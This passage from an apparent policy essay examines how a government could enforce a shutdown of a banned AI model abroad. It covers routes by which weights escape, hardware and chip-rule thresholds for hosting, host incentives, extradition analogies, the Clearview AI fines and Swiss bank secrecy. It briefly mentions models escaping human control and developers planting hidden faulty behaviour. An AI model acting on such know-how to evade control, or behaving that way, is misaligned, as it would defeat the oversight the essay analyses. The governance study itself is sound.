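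The order looked hard to carry out because Manus employees had already joined Meta's AI team and investors had received their money (Gordon 2026, *China’s decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*). But the authorities had barred the two founders from leaving China, and Meta and Manus complied. They had to separate staff, data and technology that they had already combined (eWeek, *Manus Separates From Meta as $2 Billion AI Deal Falls Apart*). In August Manus told users that it would delete some of the data they had created since the purchase.

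By 8 October Manus was independent again and had raised more than $500 million from investors including Tencent, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The company had reportedly also considered a joint venture incorporated in China, which would bring part of the business back under Chinese law.

So moving the headquarters did not put Manus beyond Beijing's reach, because Beijing could still reach its founders. The case is less informative about controlling weights, because China wanted to change who owned Manus, and the product kept running throughout. Manus also relied heavily on other companies' models, so there was no leading model to recall, and no order could undo what Meta's engineers had learned. Few democracies could keep founders in the country merely because regulators were reviewing a sale. Gordon expects some founders to set up abroad from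 the start, so the method may work less well next time even for China.

The importance of each route depends on who developed the model and whether its weights are public:

| Route | Closed model, leading US developer | Closed model, small developer or another home state | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies already abroad | Few holders, all known; foreign governments may refuse to delete theirs | Few holders, but the home state may have no power over the cloud company | Many holders, most of them unknown |
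| Publication | Preventable until it happens, then permanent | The same | Has already happened |
| Theft | Mainly a danger from states; may go unnoticed; permanent | Criminals may succeed too if security is weaker | Unnecessary |
| Distillation | Developers often notice, but too late to recall the answers | Less likely, unless the model has a rare skill | Possible without the developer noticing, but copying the weights is easier |
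| Relocation | The US can probably prevent it | Harder to notice or prevent, unless Washington helps | Makes little difference to weights already published |

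## Who would run a banned model, and what they would need

A host that has stolen, bought or downloaded the weights of a banned model still needs hardware to run them. A single copy needs so little hardware that almost any government, and many companies and criminal groups, could run one. Serving millions of people takes thousands of chips, which other governments can control much more easily than the hardware for a single copy.

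### One server or two thousand

To answer at a useful speed, a model needs its weights in the fast memory attached to the AI chips. The amount is simple to estimate:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Parameters are the numbers that make up a model's weights, and some large open-weight models have about a trillion of them. At one byte each, a trillion parameters take 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). A server with eight 192-gigabyte chips has about 1.5 terabytes of memory, so the weights fit, with about half a terabyte left for the text the model is working on.

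A server with eight of Nvidia's older H200 chips, at 141 gigabytes each, has only 1.13 terabytes of memory. The weights would still fit, but the model could handle few long documents at once, so a host would probably want two such servers. Storing each parameter in half a byte instead of one halves the memory the weights need, usually with some loss of accuracy. A model with five trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need four of the larger servers.

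A state could easily afford hardware on this scale, though it would be expensive for an individual. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a black-market price of $2.8 million for a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips. A host that could tolerate very slow answers could use ordinary server memory instead of AI chips. Storing the weights without running the model takes only a portable drive.

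A popular service needs far more than one server. Suppose that 10 million people use the model, that 2% of them are waiting for an answer at the busiest moment, and that one server can answer 100 people at once. The host then needs 2,000 servers, or 16,000 chips at eight per server. These figures are invented, and real ones depend heavily on the model and how people use it, but a popular service could realistically need thousands of servers. A host may need only one server, however, if a single user is enough to do the damage.

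### The US rule on rented chips

For years the United States restricted where advanced chips could be sent but not who could use them over a network. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that export rules did not cover providing computing power remotely, and reaffirmed this in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore company, built data centres across Southeast Asia with billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies.

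According to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026), Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew official attention to the practice. A new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know it will provide a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that later takes on such customers also needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get one.

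"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to several that share work over a network.

That limit is high compared with what one copy of a model needs. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* places the H200 in a class of chips that, according to Compute Law Blog, have a TPP below 21,000. Reaching the limit of 12 million would take at least 571 of them, or 71 servers. With chips three times as fast, it would take about 24 servers. So a Chinese company could rent a server or two abroad, run a banned model on them and stay far below the limit. On the earlier assumptions,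 71 servers could support about 355,000 users, so a service for 10 million would need about 28 times the limit.

The Bureau of Industry and Security wants to prevent advanced models from being trained or run. Its rule should make large training runs and mass services harder, but it wasn't designed to find a single copy of a model. The restrictions also depend on who the customer is, whatever model the customer runs. A host based in a country outside the embargo list could rent as much computing power as it liked.

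The same rule formally removed the unenforced Biden-era control on exporting model weights, so the United States has tightened its controls on hardware while dropping one on the weights themselves.

Even controls on hardware have been evaded. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports data from the research firm SemiAnalysis showing that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts a chip, including cooling, that would be about a million chips. China could therefore run any model it had the weights for. Chip controls could matter more for a small state or a company that needed thousands of chips and had no domestic supplier.

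### What different hosts want

Anyone with the hardware to run a banned model would still need a reason to do so. Possible hosts have different motives, so the same threat or argument will not work on all of them.

| Possible host | Why it might run the model | Scale it could reach | What might stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival power | Military or intelligence use; studying a competitor's work | A mass service, on its own chips | Fear of the model itself |
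| Ally | Independence from another state's decisions | A national service, if it can still import chips | Evidence that the ban is justified |
| Small state | Fees, jobs and investment | Whatever imported chips allow | Losing chips or trade |
| Company | Profit | Whatever it can own or rent | Prosecution; losing suppliers or customers |
| Criminal group | Attacks, fraud or resale | A few servers | Arrest; a legal model that works as well |

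A rival power already has its own models, so it gains only if the banned one is better at something. An ally is more likely to act openly. After the June suspension, a European government might argue, perhaps sincerely, that it was protecting hospitals from an arbitrary American decision. Criminals don't need permission or a large operation. By November 2026 Google had attributed the first fully automated AI cyberattack to Russian-speaking hackers, according to a headline in CyberScoop. But criminals can also download open-weight models that aren't banned, so they have a reason to seek a banned one only if it does the job better.

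Small states and companies are easier to analyse together, because one can pay the other. *AI regulation*, by Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold, models regulation and companies' responses to it as a three-step game. First, a government regulates a technology within its borders. Companies then comply, leave the market or evade the rule by moving the activity to a country with looser rules, while still hoping to serve customers in the first country. Finally, the government decides whether to tolerate the evasion or extend its law to conduct abroad.

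Companies that can influence other governments can share the profits of evasion with a state that offers looser rules, while other countries bear the harm. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, where technology companies brought well-paid jobs and exports. This encouraged the government to lower taxes and regulatory demands further, and Luxembourg and the Netherlands then matched the incentives.

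Evasion is fairly rare, even among companies that sell digital products. One reason is that companies expect governments to respond. In 2018, after a court ruled that Microsoft need not hand over emails stored in Europe, Congress required American companies to produce data wherever they kept it. The difficulty of evasion also depends on what a company has to move. A state can seize cars at a port, but it struggles to find drugs, which are small and easy to disguise, or to block a gambling website on a foreign server.

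A banned AI model can resemble either. A single copy is more like the drugs, while a service for millions depends on buildings full of expensive chips, which a government can find and seize. The model therefore suggests that companies would rarely host a banned AI model openly for a mass market, but it gives less reason to expect that small, secret operations would be rare.

Hosting a banned model may also be a poor deal for a small state. Suppose a company earns $200 million a year from the model and pays its host government a tenth, or $20 million. If sanctions would cost the country $500 million a year, a 4% chance of sanctions cancels the gain. A state already under heavy sanctions has less to lose, so it might accept the same offer.

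Lancieri and colleagues see four ways such games between states can end: separate national rules that coexist, common rules that states agree on, one large market's rules that spread everywhere because companies adopt them, or a fragmented world in which each state insists on its own rules. For AI they expect fragmentation with occasional bursts of cooperation, because too much is at stake for states to accept foreign rules. A shutdown might need only one burst of cooperation, since states that disagree about copyright and privacy could still agree that nobody should run a particular model.

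### The case for competing jurisdictions

Some people welcome the prospect of developers moving to countries with looser rules. *Will the US Be a Safe Harbor for AI*, an article first published in July 2025 in the newsletter Human Progress, argues that governments compete as restaurants do, and that a rival across the street improves a restaurant's service more than an inspector does. It also argues that heavy regulation protects established companies and that developers' ability to leave is the best check on it.

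The article compares AI to shipping, where owners register vessels under "flags of convenience", the flags of countries with lower taxes and lighter rules. Panama, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Hong Kong now account for more than half of the world's merchant capacity, while the American share has fallen from 50% in the 1950s to 0.57%. The article names Singapore, Estonia, the United Arab Emirates and El Salvador as places that could play the same role for AI start-ups.

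The case for foreign sheltering has some merit. A regulator can be wrong or vindictive, and if every country had to obey its order, nobody could show that the model was harmless. Anthropic's tests after the June suspension suggested that other available models could do what officials had feared from Fable 5. If another country had kept the model running, it might have exposed the mistake sooner.

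But diners who choose a bad restaurant mostly harm themselves. If a model running in El Salvador helps someone attack a hospital in Spain, the patients had no say in El Salvador's rules. Competition is a better guide when the people who choose looser rules also bear the consequences, as they mostly would with a model banned for giving poor tax advice.

The four countries also don't seem eager to shelter banned models. Human Progress praises them for low taxes, quick company formation and research grants. Estonia is in the EU, so the European Commission's powers apply there. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer belongs to an American company. A start-up could still move to Singapore easily, but a host that wanted thousands of chips for a banned model would probably have to ask the US government for a licence.

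### The chance that one host says yes

A shutdown fails abroad if a single host runs the model, however many others refuse. If n hosts have the weights and the hardware, and each independently has a chance p of running the model, the chance that at least one does is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Capable hosts | Chance that at least one runs the model, if p = 5% |
|---|---|
| 5 | 23% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 40 | 87% |

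This chance is 1 − h in the earlier formula for expected cost. The hardware needed affects n. If 40 states, companies and groups could run one server but only five could serve millions of people, the chance of a surviving copy is 87% and the chance of a surviving mass service is 23%, even though every host is equally reluctant.

Halving p has nearly the same effect as halving the number of hosts. With p at 2.5%, the chance that at least one of ten hosts runs the model is 22%. In practice, some hosts are more likely to agree than others. If one of the ten has a 60% chance of running the model and the other nine have 5% each, the overall chance is 75%. Persuading five of the nine to rule it out lowers that to 67%, while persuading the most likely host lowers it to 37%. A government with limited influence should use it on the host most likely to run the model, unless that host can't be persuaded.

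A host need not be greedy or hostile to run a banned model. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) describe the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. When any member of a group can act alone, and each judges the value of the action with some error, the member that overestimates it most acts. The larger the group, the more likely it is that someone makes a big enough mistake to act.

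Suppose running the model has a net value of -1, and each host's estimate of that value has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. A host that runs the model whenever its estimate is above zero will do so 16% of the time. With ten such hosts, all well-meaning, the chance that at least one runs it is 82%. To bring that chance back down to 16%, each host would have to refuse unless its estimate exceeded about 1.1. Because of this effect, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg argue that people in this position should be more willing to defer to the group. Their advice suits an ally that doubts a ban in good faith, but it would not restrain a criminal gang, which may judge the harm correctly and not care.

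The formula also assumes that hosts decide independently, but they probably will not, because they see the same evidence. Suppose the evidence for a ban has an 80% chance of being convincing and a 20% chance of being weak, and each host has a 1% chance of running the model in the first case and a 21% chance in the second. The average is still 5% per host, but the chance that at least one runs the model falls from 40% to 26% for ten hosts, and from 87% to 46% for 40 hosts, because hosts now tend to accept or refuse together. With ten hosts, most of the remaining risk comes from cases where the evidence is weak, which is another reason for a government to publish its evidence where it can.

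Decisions can also depend on each other directly. If a state thinks a rival will run the model anyway, refusing gains it little, so it may run the model too. If that suspicion raises p from 5% to 15% for each of ten hosts, the chance that at least one runs the model doubles from about 40% to about 80%. One host's decision can also make others less likely to run the model. Once one company offers it cheaply, hosts that are content to use that copy have less reason to risk running their own. This reduces the number of copies but does little to prevent the first.

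### Reasons to refuse

A host's most obvious reason to refuse a banned model is the danger that prompted the ban. That danger should weigh heavily if it would fall on the host, as with a model that works against its operators.

China's government is the most capable potential host of an American model, and there is some evidence that people close to its leadership take this danger seriously. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026; roughly, "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing Yuan warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an intelligence explosion, and that the result might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan also argues that no country can manage such risks alone. The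 journal's website repeated the warning on 27 November in an extract, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

The warning is in line with The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), which reported in September that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers describe. But an essay in a party journal does not amount to a decision by China's security services about a particular model.

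The rest of the essay gives less reason to expect Beijing to enforce an American ban. Qing Yuan defends each state's right to choose rules that suit its own conditions, rejects a single regulatory template, and objects to countries that put their own security above that of others. Qing Yuan also blames unilateral export controls for eroding trust between the major powers, and proposes starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief and climate warnings. A government that held these views might well refuse to run a model it thought uncontrollable, but it would want to judge that for itself and would be unlikely to accept a letter from the Commerce Department as proof.

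A banned model may attract hosts if its danger is a skill they can direct at others, such as breaking into computers. Suppose each of ten hosts independently has a 2% chance of running a model banned for escaping control and a 10% chance of running one banned for its hacking ability. The chance that at least one host runs the model is 18% for the first and 65% for the second.

Distrust of a foreign model is a weaker deterrent. The developer could have trained the model to behave badly in circumstances the host would not think to test, and a host that stole the weights could hardly ask for assurances. The Pentagon had a similar worry about an American supplier. But a host can reduce the risk by keeping the model on an isolated network and using it for work that people can check, such as finding flaws in software. With the weights, its engineers can also examine and retrain the model. The Straits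 Times notes that Chinese developers promote open-weight models partly on the grounds that security teams can inspect and modify them. Inspection may miss a well-hidden fault, so distrust should keep a careful government from giving a foreign model control of anything important, but it probably won't stop the government from running one.

Ageing erodes a banned model's value more slowly. Without updates from its developer, the model's knowledge of software and events goes out of date. The host can connect it to a search engine or train it further, but competing models keep improving. If legal open-weight models are about a year behind the leaders, a banned model that was the best in the world will have little general advantage left after about a year. A rare skill might stay valuable for longer, especially against old computer systems that nobody updates. Most hosts will therefore be most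 tempted to run the model just after the ban, when other governments have had the least time to organise a response.

Retaliation could deter hosts that other states can identify and hurt. The Bureau of Industry and Security has warned countries that tolerate evasion of its chip rule to expect consequences such as import restrictions and tighter controls on chips. The same measures could apply to a state that sheltered a banned model. The credibility of such threats is uncertain, partly because the US government was divided over the chip rule. Officials at the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it. The Commerce Department would have to enforce it, but Chris McGuire, a former State Department official quoted by TechSpot, believes that the department resisted publishing it "to the bitter end".

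Other powers can retaliate too. China's Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures a day after the United States announced the rule, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). A small state under pressure from both countries might decide that helping to enforce an American shutdown would hurt it more than ignoring one.

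## Whether extradition rules can be applied to AI models

Extradition is the formal surrender of a person by one state to another, at the second state's request, for trial or punishment. States have long experience deciding when to grant or refuse it. No treaty extends extradition to AI models, so its rules apply to them only by analogy. The analogy is still useful for designing a duty to shut down models in other countries, because governments would probably resist such a duty for many of the same reasons they refuse extradition.

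### How extradition works

The United States has extradition treaties with more than a hundred countries. *An Abridged Sketch of Extradition To and From the United States* (Doyle, 2016) describes how one of them can seek a suspect who is in the United States. The foreign government sends the State Department a request with the documents the treaty requires. If it fears the suspect will flee, it can ask for a provisional arrest and send the documents later. The Justice Department reviews the request, a federal prosecutor obtains a warrant, and a judge holds a hearing.

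At the hearing, which is not a trial, the judge checks that a treaty is in force, that the person held is the one named in the request, that the treaty covers the offence, and that there is probable cause to believe the suspect committed it. Hearsay can be enough to establish probable cause. If the request passes, the judge certifies the case and the Secretary of State decides whether to hand the suspect over. If the judge refuses, the requesting government can try again before a different judge.

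States refuse extradition requests on several grounds. The simplest is that no treaty exists, although Britain can make a special arrangement for a single case, according to the government's guidance *Extradition*. Another is that the conduct is lawful in the state that receives the request. Most treaties require dual criminality, meaning that both states treat the conduct as a serious crime.

A third ground for refusal is that the offence was political. American courts generally accept this only if the crime was part of a violent disturbance such as a war or rebellion, and many newer treaties exclude terrorism from the exception. States may also refuse to surrender their own nationals, which Doyle considers probably the greatest obstacle to extradition. Newer treaties often forbid such refusals, or require a state that refuses to consider prosecuting the suspect at home.

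Finally, a state may fear that the suspect will be treated unfairly. Countries that have abolished the death penalty often want a promise that the suspect will not be executed, and the UN Convention against Torture prohibits surrendering anyone when there are substantial grounds to expect torture. American judges, however, do not usually examine the other country's justice system.

Under the rule of specialty, the requesting state may try a surrendered person only for the offences named in its request, unless the surrendering state agrees to more. Without this rule, a government could have a critic extradited on a charge of fraud and then try them for sedition.

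Extradition rules already cover some of the people who might run a banned model. Stealing weights would be a crime in many countries, so an engineer who stole them and fled might well face extradition for theft. But under the rule of specialty, the home state could not add a charge of defying its shutdown order. The engineer's colleagues could also keep the server running after the extradition. If the host had lawfully downloaded an open-weight model, the home state might have no crime to name in its request.

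### The case of Hissène Habré

Some treaties prevent a state from simply refusing to extradite a suspect. Under the Convention against Torture, a state that finds a suspected torturer on its territory must extradite the person or submit the case to its own prosecutors. Lawyers call this the duty to extradite or prosecute.

Hissène Habré was president of Chad from 1982 to 1990. His political police caused tens of thousands of deaths, according to the International Crimes Database's *Belgium v. Senegal*. After losing power he fled to Senegal. In January 2000 seven Chadians and a victims' association filed a complaint against him in Dakar, but the Senegalese courts dismissed it because they had no jurisdiction over torture committed abroad. Other victims had complained in Belgium, which asked for his extradition in 2005. A court in Dakar declined to rule on the request because he had been a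 head of state.

Belgium sued Senegal in February 2009 over Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad. In *Questions relating to the Obligation to Prosecute or Extradite* (2012), the International Court of Justice found that Senegal had to submit his case for prosecution "without further delay" if it did not extradite him. Andenas and Weatherall (2013) point out in *International Court of Justice* that this was the court's first ruling on the duty to prosecute or extradite. Senegal and the African Union then created a special court in Dakar, which convicted Habré in May 2016 and sentenced him to life imprisonment.

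Belgium could not arrest Habré in Senegal, but the treaty duty gave it a legal claim that Senegal eventually met. The ruling came more than 12 years after the first complaint, and the conviction more than 16 years after it. Even a dispute that moved ten times as fast would take about 20 months, which is probably longer than a banned model would keep its general lead over legal ones.

Part of the delay came from gaps in Senegal's own law, which it changed in 2007 so that its courts could try torture committed abroad. A state that agreed to shut down foreign models could face the same problem if no statute allowed its officials to enter a data centre and shut down a model. It would need to pass such a law before the first request arrived.

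### What the rules would become for a model

| Extradition rule | Counterpart for a model |
|---|---|
| Surrender of the suspect | The requested state disables the model on its territory |
| Provisional arrest | The requested state suspends the model while it waits for evidence |
| Dual criminality | Both states ban running the model |
| Political offence | The requested state claims a national security need |
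| Refusal to surrender nationals | The requested state protects a model from one of its own companies |
| Fear of unfair treatment | The requested state thinks the ban is arbitrary or protects a competitor |
| Specialty | The requesting state may use the evidence and access it receives only to enforce the shutdown named in its request |

Surrender is the part of extradition that changes most when applied to AI models. Sending a fugitive home removes the fugitive from the country of refuge, but sending a copy of a model's weights leaves the original behind. The requesting state probably has the weights already, so another copy would gain it little and create one more file to guard. It needs the requested state to shut the model down locally. Officials could seal a stored copy, instead of deleting it, until a court had heard the host's objections.

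The order of events would also have to change, with the requested state suspending the model before it holds the hearing. In Britain, the judge at the first appearance schedules the extradition hearing to start within two months, according to the Crown Prosecution Service. A suspect can be held in custody for that time, but a host with two months' notice could put copies of a model in a dozen countries. A terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. A mistaken suspension could cut off a hospital that relies on the model, which is a reason to give the requesting state only a few days to produce its evidence.

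Identifying the model would be easy if the host had not altered it, because a short digital fingerprint computed from the file would match that of the original. But even slight retraining changes the fingerprint, and experts would then have to compare the weights or test the model's behaviour.

Dual criminality would exclude many orders that a government might want to enforce abroad. The June 2026 letter to Anthropic would have failed this test. The law still allowed Americans to use Fable 5, so Washington could hardly have asked France to treat running it as a crime. A home state that bans a model but keeps it for its own military has a similar problem, because other governments can reply that the model cannot be too dangerous to run.

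Older extradition treaties often list the crimes they cover, while newer ones generally cover any conduct that both states punish as a serious crime. A treaty on AI models could use either method. A list of banned models would be clear but would need constant additions. A ban on any model with a certain dangerous ability would not need those additions, but the two states might disagree about whether a particular model had that ability.

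National security would probably be the hardest exception to limit. An American judge can examine whether a killing was part of a rebellion. A judge would find it much harder to question a defence ministry that says it needs a model and cannot explain why without revealing secrets. States could narrow the exception as they narrowed the one for political offences, for example by refusing to apply it to models banned for escaping human control. They could also adapt the duty to extradite or prosecute, so that a state that refused to disable a model would have to confine it to an isolated network and let nobody outside the government use it. This would leave a copy running but would at least prevent anyone from offering it as a commercial service.

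The same compromise could help when a state protects one of its own companies. China would be unlikely to disable a Moonshot model because Washington asked, but it might agree to test the model and restrict it under Chinese law if the tests confirmed the danger. Fear of an arbitrary ban is harder to address. Few governments would trust a rival's technical findings the way American judges may be willing to trust another country's courts, so the requesting state would have to share its evidence. The counterpart of the specialty rule would matter here, because a host asked to open its servers might suspect the requesting state of looking for trade secrets.

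### Orders and fines against Clearview AI

European regulators have spent five years trying to enforce orders against Clearview AI, a New York company that collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of its database, mainly to police forces and other government agencies. The regulators found that it had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, or the version Britain kept after leaving the EU. They ordered it to stop processing people's data and delete what it held. These orders concerned a database more than a model, but Clearview, like a host in a safe haven, operates from a country that does not share the ban.

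Privacy International's *Challenge against Clearview AI in Europe*, a record kept by one of the groups that complained about the company, covers the first five countries below. The Library of Congress's *Netherlands* (2024) describes the Dutch decision.

| Country | Fine | Order |
|---|---|---|
| France | €20 million in 2022; €5.2 million more in 2023 | Stop processing and delete data on people in France |
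| Italy | €20 million in 2022 | Stop processing and delete data |
| Britain | £7.55 million in 2022 | Stop processing and delete data on UK residents |
| Greece | €20 million in 2022 | Stop collecting and delete data on people in Greece |
| Austria | None | Erase one complainant's data and appoint an EU representative |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million in 2024 | Four orders that together would end its operations in the EU |

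France fined Clearview a second time because the company sent no proof that it had obeyed the first decision, according to the EDPB's *Facial recognition* (2023). The Dutch regulator could impose up to €5.1 million more in penalties if the violations continued.

The fines from EU countries add up to €95.7 million. Clearview had paid none of it by April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by Greek and Italian journalists. It apparently had not deleted Europeans' data either, although it told Hamburg's regulator that it had deleted certain data. Its former chief executive argued that nobody can tell from a photograph whether a person is a French citizen. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb still described the fines as unpaid, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for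 suspected privacy violations* (2025).

Greece's consulate in New York tried to serve the decision on Clearview, but in September 2024 it recorded that no representative had come to receive it. A Greek official told Solomon that the regulator had chosen the maximum fine to name and shame the company and did not expect to be paid.

The regulators may have had more effect on the European market. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, and Solomon found that people there could apparently reach its service only by disguising their location. The Dutch regulator also warned Dutch organisations that they could face penalties for using it. This resembles the second degree of shutdown, withdrawal from one market. Clearview's American customers still include US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, so the American government has its own reason not to help the Europeans.

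Britain is the only one of these countries where Clearview has challenged the regulator in court. In October 2023 a tribunal ruled that the Information Commissioner, the British privacy regulator, had no jurisdiction to issue the fine and the order. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025). It held that UK law covers a foreign company whose data processing relates to monitoring people in Britain, even if the company's customers do the monitoring. It also rejected Clearview's argument that its work for foreign security agencies put it outside the law. The case then went back to the lower tribunal to decide the rest of the appeal.

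Clearview appealed again, and the Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that its lawyers argued a deletion order could end its business. An order the company had to obey could do that, but Clearview has stayed in business for years while apparently ignoring similar orders from EU regulators.

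According to Privacy International's account of the appeal, relayed in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026), Clearview does not claim state immunity for its own activities but argues that its processing falls outside UK law when it is part of a service to foreign states. If the court rejects this argument, a company that ran a banned model for a foreign ministry would find it harder to avoid UK law on the ground that its customer is a state. The ministry itself could still claim immunity. A victory for the Information Commissioner would establish only that the order was within British jurisdiction, and enforcing it in New York would require an American court or agency.

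### Reaching evidence and assets

International law distinguishes between applying a law to conduct abroad and enforcing it there. *Report on extraterritorial enforcement of GDPR* (Kastlová 2024), written for the board of EU privacy regulators, explains that a state may not take official action on another's territory without its consent. For example, a French inspector may not search a server in Virginia without US consent, even if French law covers what the server is doing.

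A mutual legal assistance treaty is one way to obtain that consent. Under such a treaty, a state gathers evidence on its own territory for another state's criminal case. For a banned model, the evidence might be records of who rented a server or paid for the service. If police seized the server as evidence, they would also stop the copy running on it. Some of these treaties are less demanding than extradition, such as the one between the United States and Poland, which provides for help whether or not the conduct is a crime in the state that receives the request. The American treaty with the Czech Republic is stricter. It allows the receiving state to refuse if the conduct is lawful there and the help would require a court order.

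Mutual legal assistance is available only for criminal matters. The agreement between the EU and the United States lets administrative regulators use it only if they expect their investigation to lead to a prosecution. A government that wanted to use these treaties against a host would therefore have to make defying a shutdown order a crime, not just a regulatory breach.

Collecting money is harder than collecting evidence. American courts do not enforce foreign taxes, fines or penalties, so Kastlová thinks a GDPR fine almost certainly could not be collected there. A 2019 convention on recognising foreign judgments does not help, because it excludes administrative matters and privacy, and the United States had signed but not ratified it when she wrote. American courts are more open to claims for compensation. An Arizona court once recognised a foreign regulator's claim for the cost of its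 investigation, and people harmed by a model might be able to enforce a foreign award of damages.

An American court might be slightly more likely to enforce a foreign shutdown order than a foreign fine, because the order does not demand money and its purpose could be to prevent harm rather than to punish. However, the court would choose the remedy and might object on free speech grounds. An English court would probably refuse to enforce the order, because English courts do not enforce another state's public law of any kind, including its penal and tax laws.

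Regulators can also cooperate voluntarily. The US Federal Trade Commission has agreements with the Dutch and Irish privacy regulators, but these are not binding, and the Dutch one covers only practices that both countries prohibit, a limit similar to dual criminality. A country that issues an order needs none of these tools if the company has property there, which is why EU regulators can collect from Google and Amazon. A host that sold a banned model openly in Europe would be open to the same kind of enforcement, but a criminal group with one server would not.

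In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria, one of the countries that make some privacy violations a crime. Max Schrems, who leads the group, said "we even run cross-border criminal procedures for stolen bikes". If prosecutors take up the case, they could ask the United States for evidence, and the managers would risk arrest if they travelled to Europe. But an extradition request would probably fail for lack of dual criminality, and the prosecutors would have no power over Clearview's servers in America unless the US government agreed, willingly or under pressure.

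## How safe havens for money and cybercrime have been closed or have survived

European regulators could not enforce their ban on Clearview AI because the company kept its servers and money in a country with no such ban. Governments have faced the same obstacle with hidden bank accounts, laundered money and ransomware, and have sometimes forced the haven to change.

### The argument that AI will move offshore

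In *Offshore*, Nussbaum (2023) predicts that companies will move AI between jurisdictions much as the rich move money. He imagines a firm that wants to use a text-writing model without safeguards to swing an election in a neighbouring country. A holding company in Bermuda licenses the model from Ireland, buys training data from a country with weak privacy law, leases a data centre in Brazil and sends the profits to Guernsey, so each country sees only its own part of the operation.

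Like Human Progress, Nussbaum compares AI to ships under flags of convenience, but he sees them as a warning. He reasons that if regulators cannot keep control of ships, which are enormous and easy to track, AI systems will be even harder to control.

A ship registered in Panama still has to call at ports such as Rotterdam or Los Angeles, which could turn it away. They generally let it in because importers want the cargo and governments accept the foreign flag. The success of such flags is therefore poor evidence of what would happen if the states that control access wanted to close a haven.

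Nussbaum concedes that in 2023 the most effective AI systems belonged to large firms with a lot to lose, but he expects smaller and cheaper models to spread to less careful owners. His main remedy is to make technology companies check their customers, as banks must. He admits this may not work very well, since similar efforts against money laundering have had limited success. Governments have done much better against bank secrecy.

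### How Switzerland gave up bank secrecy

Swiss law used to forbid banks from giving customer data to anyone, including a foreign state. Two US Senate reports found that Americans had not declared 85–95% of their accounts at the Swiss banks UBS and Credit Suisse in 2007–2008.

American prosecutors then threatened to charge UBS, Switzerland's largest bank, with helping its customers evade tax. Swissinfo's *The power the US wields over the Swiss financial centre* explains that an indictment could have ruined UBS before any trial, because US law allows customers and trading partners to end their dealings with a bank that faces charges. In February 2009 the Swiss financial regulator ordered the bank to hand over the names of about 250 customers, despite the secrecy law. UBS also paid $780 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *UBS Enters into Deferred Prosecution Agreement*.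 A second agreement that August covered thousands more accounts.

Wegelin, the oldest private bank in Switzerland, knowingly took over some of UBS's American customers and complied with Swiss law throughout. In January 2012 it received notice that it would face charges in three weeks. Its partners sold most of the business within that time, and the rest, which held the American accounts, later collapsed.

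Emmenegger (2017), in *Swiss banking secrecy and the problem of international cooperation in tax matters*, argues that Switzerland gave in because it depended on its largest banks, which needed the American financial market. The UBS scandal also gave other countries a common target, and after the bank publicly admitted wrongdoing, Switzerland could no longer easily obstruct joint action.

In 2010, the United States extended its demand to banks everywhere with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires them to report Americans' accounts or face penalties. Other countries followed with the Common Reporting Standard, under which banks report foreigners' accounts each year to the local tax office, which passes the details to the owners' home countries. These exchanges began in 2017, and *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello, 2026) counts 125 participating tax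 administrations in 2025.

Before automatic exchange of information, a tax office had to suspect someone and then ask the haven about that person. *Global Financial Transparency and Offshore Wealth Accumulation* (Alstadsæter, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such requests had little effect. Its own data come from Norway and match bank transfers to tax returns. Before governments committed to automatic exchange in 2013, households that sent large sums to tax havens went on to pay about 7% less tax. After 2013, the drop was below 1% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

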